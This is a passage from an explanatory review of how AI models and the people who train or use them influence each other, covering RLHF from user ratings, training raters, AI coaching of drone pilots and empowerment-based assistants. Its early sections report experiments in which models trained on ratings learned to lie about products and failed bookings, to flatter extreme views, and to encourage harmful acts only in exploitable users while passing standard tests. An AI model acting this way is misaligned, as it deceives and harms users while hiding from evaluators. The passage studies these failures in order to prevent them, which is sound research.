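Later work suggests that the timing of the rating matters a great deal. In a simulated marketplace, *RLHS* (2025) found that ordinary RLHF steadily raised users' satisfaction while the real value of the help fell sharply. In one example, the model learned to claim falsely that a product had 8K resolution. When the rating came after a simulation of what happened next, the model correctly said that a product lacked a feature, and its help became more valuable as training went on. An accounts office could similarly have the clerk grade a batch only after complaints have had time to arrive.

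Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the main earlier experiment on user feedback, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then used the updated model in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

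| Conversation | What the model learned to do | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user was tempted by | Exploited a wish for approval |
| Politics | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Exploited a taste for agreement |
| Booking a trip | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded | Created a false belief about the booking |
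| Advice on a risky act | Leave out the drawbacks | Changed the user's decision, and through it the later ratings |

The advice conversations come closest to steering the teacher. For example, a simulated user was unsure whether to try smoking, and the model made them more likely to try it. The user then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. But the researchers had programmed the good experience, which they acknowledge was unrealistic. The simulated users also started afresh in every conversation, so the study couldn't show a lasting change in anyone's judgement.

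In another version of the therapy conversations, the researchers made only some of the users easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The model clearly could give good advice, so this case doesn't meet the condition that the agent still lacks the ability. It would have passed a solo test with ordinary users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often showed no change after training.

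Williams and colleagues tried two ways to fix this. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests, but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

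A rating given afterwards should handle the false booking better than such a filter, because the user will find out at the airport that there is no ticket. It would help less with the smoker, who may feel fine for years. *RLHS* also relied on simulated consequences, so its success depends on whether the simulation includes the consequences that matter.

Debate is another proposed remedy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies it to training in which an AI gives the feedback, so its results wouldn't show whether debate protects a human rater from persuasion.

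The largest model in either 2024 study had 27 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with the leading models of 2026. Newer models may be better at persuading people, but they are also better at many of the tasks, so they depend less on persuasion to win approval.

### Training people to fit the algorithm

Designers can also change the teacher deliberately. A program that learns from people's comparisons has to assume something about how people make them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people can learn to compare things the way the program assumes.

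Their participants compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. In a simple version of the game, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose the van starts six moves away, and we compare two routes of three moves each:

- Route A picks up a coin on a detour and ends five moves from the destination. It has scored −2 so far and can finish with 43.
- Route B heads straight for the destination and ends three moves away. It has scored −3 so far and can finish with 44.

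Someone who considers only the *partial return*, the points earned so far, should prefer A, while someone who considers *regret*, the points lost compared with the best possible play, should prefer B. With β = 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A under the partial-return rule and 27% under the regret rule. A program that assumes the wrong rule will therefore misread people's choices.

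The researchers tried to get people to follow one rule or the other more closely. They displayed the relevant numbers next to each route, taught people to calculate them, or changed the question. To encourage the regret rule, for example, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making". The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule, and whether the program then learned a better reward than it did from people who received no intervention.

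| Intervention | Rule | Match without it | Match with it | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Lessons | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No, worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Lessons, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
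| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because outside an experiment the designer doesn't know the true reward and so can't display the numbers. The others involved nine or ten people per group, and the researchers judged the results in the last column from graphs, without a statistical test.

When people's choices matched the rule more often, the program usually learned a better reward, but lessons in partial return were an exception. After those lessons, people's choices matched the rule much more often, yet the program learned a worse reward. The researchers attribute this partly to a gap in the routes they showed people. Adding 2 points to every move raises the totals of two equally long routes by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one scores higher. But if the van should lose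 1 point per move, the extra 2 points make it gain 1 instead, and it does best by driving around forever. Comparisons between equally long routes can't rule out this mistake, even if people follow the rule perfectly.

Routes that reach the destination early can rule it out, because the van stops earning points there. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included such routes, the program learned good rewards more often. People were already answering the way the algorithm assumed, but the designer hadn't asked them for enough comparisons of this kind.

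The reverse happened in the different game, where lessons in regret didn't bring people's choices any closer to the regret rule, but the learned reward still improved. So how closely people's choices match the algorithm's model is an unreliable measure of what the algorithm has learned.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. By that standard, their lessons are teaching rather than steering. But participants in the main lessons found the regret rule more natural than the partial-return rule, rating them 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Someone who follows a rule she half disagrees with may give consistent answers that misrepresent her wishes. The researchers could check for this in their experiment because they had assigned the points themselves.

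A firm that trains its clerk to grade the assistant can't look up her true reward. Suppose it tells her to count only the invoices that are already in the right pile. Her grades would become more consistent, but she would also give higher grades to an assistant that places the easy invoices quickly and never gets to the rest. Training her is worthwhile if the assistant's later work improves by a measure that doesn't depend on her grades, such as the number of complaints from people who receive the batches.

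### Who does the work

None of these experiments let a person take over the model's task. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could approve or reject a program, but they couldn't submit their own. They rated what the model wrote, so making someone a better programmer would not have improved the model's ratings.

The evidence here is about models that exploit or steer people's judgement, and it doesn't show a model passing its task to the human. The booking assistant came closest when it avoided a bad rating by persuading users to give up on a trip, but the users didn't book the trip themselves.

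## When teaching the human is the aim

If the clerk gets better at sorting and her assistant doesn't, that is a failure only because the firm wanted the assistant to learn. Another firm might have good reasons to want this result.

### Why leave the skill with a person?

A person may want to learn a task because she wants to do it herself. Someone who takes up drone racing wants to fly the drone, so a machine that wins races for her is no use to her. People can also value the work they do for pay, as a clerk does if she enjoys handling a difficult supplier.

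Somebody also has to be able to check the machine. Suppose the assistant sorts 90 of every 100 batches correctly, and the clerk checks it by sorting them all again herself. If she gets only half of them right, she corrects about 5 of its 10 mistakes but also objects to 45 batches that were fine. If she gets 90% right, she corrects 9 mistakes and wrongly objects to 9 batches. (This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's.)

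The office may also need her skill when the assistant is unavailable. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that constant help from an AI can make people's skills stagnate or decline.

The main argument against making the human's learning the aim is that it takes more of the person's time. In the 20-batch example, a coached clerk works on every batch, while a clerk who trains her assistant works on five. Besides, the firm bought the assistant to take over the sorting. The firm can copy a trained assistant to its other offices, but it loses the clerk's skill when she leaves. People also don't want to learn every task, and most are content not to know how their payslips are calculated.

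Mirsky and colleagues suggest weighing these reasons with a method from a 2010 paper by Stone and Kraus. An agent should treat explaining like any other action and compare its later benefit with what the pair loses while the agent isn't doing the work. Suppose the assistant can already sort, and coaching the clerk takes up two batches that it would have sorted for a total of 18 points. She then earns 4 more points on each batch she sorts herself. Leaving her effort aside, the coaching is worthwhile if she will sort at least five batches alone. At 100 batches a week, one day without the assistant would be enough.

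### Scoring a coach by the learner's unaided work

A designer can favour human skill by adding the person's score on a solo test to the total. Suppose the clerk loses 3 points of effort per batch, so that the office earns 120 points if the assistant learns and 102 if it coaches her. On a solo test of 10 batches, she scores 50 without coaching and 90 with it. If the firm adds w times her test score to the office's points, coaching is better when 102 + 90w is greater than 120 + 50w, which means w is above 0.45.

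Wang and colleagues base a whole training method on this idea. Their coach's reward, the *value of independence*, is the task reward the learner could expect if the coach stopped helping now:

E[ Σ γᵏ · r(sₜ₊ₖ, aᴸₜ₊ₖ) ], with no help from the coach,

where r is the task reward, s the state and aᴸ the learner's action. The learner, by contrast, wants the best result with help included, and might happily let the coach fly. Since the two have different rewards, this is not an assistance game. The coach will sometimes let the learner crash when she would have preferred it to step in.

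The coach helps by mixing her command with that of an expert program:

command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command.

The coach sets the level of help, λ, from 0, where the learner flies alone, to 1, where the expert takes over. The researchers trained the expert first, so the coach only had to learn how much to help at each moment. An expert rewarded only for racing well often turned in ways a beginner would find hard to follow, so the researchers also rewarded it for facing the next gate and penalised excessive speed and tilt.

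The coach trained on simulated learners, each with a skill level θ between 0 and 1. A beginner's commands are almost random, while a skilled learner's are close to the expert's. After a success, θ rises with probability α_S, and after a failure it rises with probability α_F. If p is the chance of success, the chance of improving is

p·α_S + (1 − p)·α_F.

The researchers assumed that beginners learn most from successes and that skilled learners learn more from their mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of improving after a success (α_S) and a 5% chance after a failure (α_F). Help that raises her success rate from 50% to 90% raises her overall chance of improving from 22.5% to 36.5%. If α_S is 10% and α_F is 30% for a better pilot, the same help lowers his chance from 20% to 12%. The coach should therefore help the beginner and let the better pilot make mistakes.

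Calculating the value of independence throughout training would take too much computation, so the coach earns reward whenever the learner's skill, θ, rises. Wang and colleagues prove that if one coach gives learners at least as good a chance of improving as another at every skill level, it also does at least as well on the value of independence, averaged over starting positions. The proof assumes that skill never falls during practice and that more skilled learners do at least as well alone as less skilled ones.

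This result depends on learning rules the researchers wrote themselves. They varied the probabilities during training so that the coach would suit different learners, but only a trial with people could show whether real pilots learn similarly.

### The drone-racing trial

In the trial, 33 people, nearly all with little or no experience, steered a simulated drone through 12 gates while a program controlled the thrust and pitch. Each person flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with one of three AI coaches (about 40 minutes), then two more laps alone.

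One group trained with the new coach, which estimated each pilot's skill from how quickly she passed each gate. It had her fly alone after every third lap to measure her skill more clearly. The second group's coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the third group's changed the pilot's commands as little as it could while keeping her safe and on course. All three coaches gave the same spoken and visual hints.

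| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| New coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal help | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The pilots flew the test laps without help, so the laps measure their own skill. The evidence that the new coach is better than the other two is weaker. With only 11 people per group, the p-values for the differences between coaches ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. No group practised without a coach, so some of the improvement may have come simply from flying 15 laps. The final test came right after the coaching, so we don't know how well the pilots would have flown a month later.

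### Rewarding a person's influence

A designer has to specify the task to use the value of independence. An *empowerment* objective avoids this by rewarding the agent for increasing how much the person's actions affect what happens later, whatever her goal.

The original measure, from 2005, is the greatest influence an actor could have under any behaviour. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use *effective empowerment*, the influence a person has when she behaves as she actually does:

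E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aᴴₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Here aᴴ is the human's action, s the current state and s⁺ a state some random number of steps later. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing her action helps predict that later state.

Suppose the clerk sends each batch to one of two departments and chooses them equally often. A correctly sorted batch arrives, while a badly sorted one comes back. For the moment, count only her choice of department as her action. Her influence per batch is then:

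| Who sorts | Who chooses the department | Clerk's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk, 50% right | Clerk | 0.5 bits |
| Clerk, 90% right after coaching | Clerk | 0.9 bits |
| Assistant, 90% right | Assistant | 0 bits |
| Assistant, 90% right | Clerk | 0.9 bits |

Under the empowerment objective, an assistant that takes over both the sorting and the choice earns no reward, however well it sorts, and therefore scores worse than one that coaches the clerk. But an assistant that learns to sort and follows the clerk's choice earns as much as one that coaches her, so empowerment gives an agent a reason to leave decisions with a person, but not necessarily to leave her with the skill.

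To measure influence in larger settings, Myers and colleagues train one predictor of the future that uses the human's action and another that ignores it. The assistant's reward is

log [ P(future | state, human's action) / P(future | state) ].

With the uncoached clerk, each department receives a quarter of all batches, but the department she chooses for a particular batch has a 50% chance of getting it. The ratio is therefore 2 when a batch arrives, which gives 1 bit, and 1 when it comes back, which gives 0 bits. The average is 0.5 bits, as in the table.

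Tests of the method used simulated partners. In one game, the partner walked to a goal while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the method did about as well as an earlier one that estimated influence from random moves. On the harder versions, it did much better than the earlier method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

In a cooking game, the new assistant was paired with a program trained to imitate people. The pairs scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 points in three kitchens, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 when the assistant was random. In one game, the assistant ignored a nearly full pot, waited for its partner to put an onion in another pot, then added one there too. This helps if the partner's choice of pot was part of a plan, but wastes time if it was a mistake.

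Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The average covers a very wide range of possible goals, so the result doesn't guarantee that a clerk with one particular goal will achieve it.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reason that a programmer gains little influence over the finished program by writing a line anyone could have predicted. They therefore train an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

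The method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of 92%, but adding the fourth lowers that to 37%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

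In the main simulations, where a language model played the programmer, the threshold was about 80%. With an assistant built on a small Llama model, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the strongest alternative.

The researchers then ran a trial with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. By the paper's formula, the threshold in this trial was only about 6%, so the trained assistant would also have written the fourth piece in the example.

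| | With empowerment training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 people said they would prefer the trained assistant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Judging from the averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other. The trained assistant's advantage was interrupting people less and giving them less to delete.

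Ellis and colleagues didn't test whether people could program better without the assistant afterwards. Leaving the decisions to a programmer may give her more practice at making them, but a beginner may also need practice writing the routine lines that the assistant writes for her. One measure in the simulations deducts points for everything the programmer has to read or write, so an assistant that taught her to write more of the program herself could score lower.

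### Where empowerment goes wrong

The result depends on what the designer counts as an action. In the table above, the action was the clerk's choice of department. If the action is instead putting an invoice in one of two piles, she determines where it goes even if she always picks the wrong pile. Her influence on the piles is then already at its maximum, so coaching can't increase it.

Some things people want also reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child but will then have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that tried only to keep options open might discourage the couple from having a child, or somebody else from spending years learning the violin.

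Empowering one person can take influence away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes that could block the way. They tested four types of assistant in 100 random layouts each, from one that could only push nearby boxes to one that could move any box and freeze the bystander.

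Assistants trained to empower the user left the bystander with less influence than a random assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the type of assistant. For assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped her reach it, the range was 49% to 96%. The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander, so empowerment was the safer of the two objectives for a powerful assistant.

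The assistant sometimes harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box that the assistant could have moved at any time. The assistant learned to leave the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An invoice assistant that empowered one clerk might similarly give her all the interesting batches, leaving a colleague with little to learn from.

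Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's influence. Of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The designer still has to decide how much each person's influence should count.

### Measuring both sides over time

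Mirsky and colleagues propose following both the person and the agent after they work together. Researchers would check whether the agent remembers corrections and whether the person can use what she learned in new situations. They would also change the goal or the team members to see whether the partnership adapts. Besides task performance, they would record how much correcting the person has to do, whether she relies on the agent when she should, how well she keeps her skill, and how the pair recovers from misunderstandings. Simulated partners can help find problems, but Mirsky and colleagues say tests with them can't replace evidence from people.

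The drone trial covers part of this because it tested the pilots alone before and after coaching. The programming trial could have ended with a similar test by giving each person another problem to solve alone.

### Telling aim from accident

Teaching the human was the aim if the designer said so before training, the person agreed to it, and somebody measured how well the person did the task without the machine. If a firm buys an assistant to take over sorting and only the clerk gets better at it, the firm can't claim afterwards that the assistant was meant to be a coach.

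The person's agreement matters because a coach may hold back help it could give. A pilot who has asked for lessons can expect to crash a few times. A clerk who believes the assistant is there to reduce her workload hasn't agreed to be left the difficult invoices for practice. If her manager wants her to learn, the manager should ask her and allow time for it.

Without a measurement, the firm can't claim that its coach works, even if it planned the coaching and the clerk agreed to it. Her batches may be coming back less often because the assistant prompts her before each mistake. Only a solo test with the prompts turned off can show whether she has learned the task.
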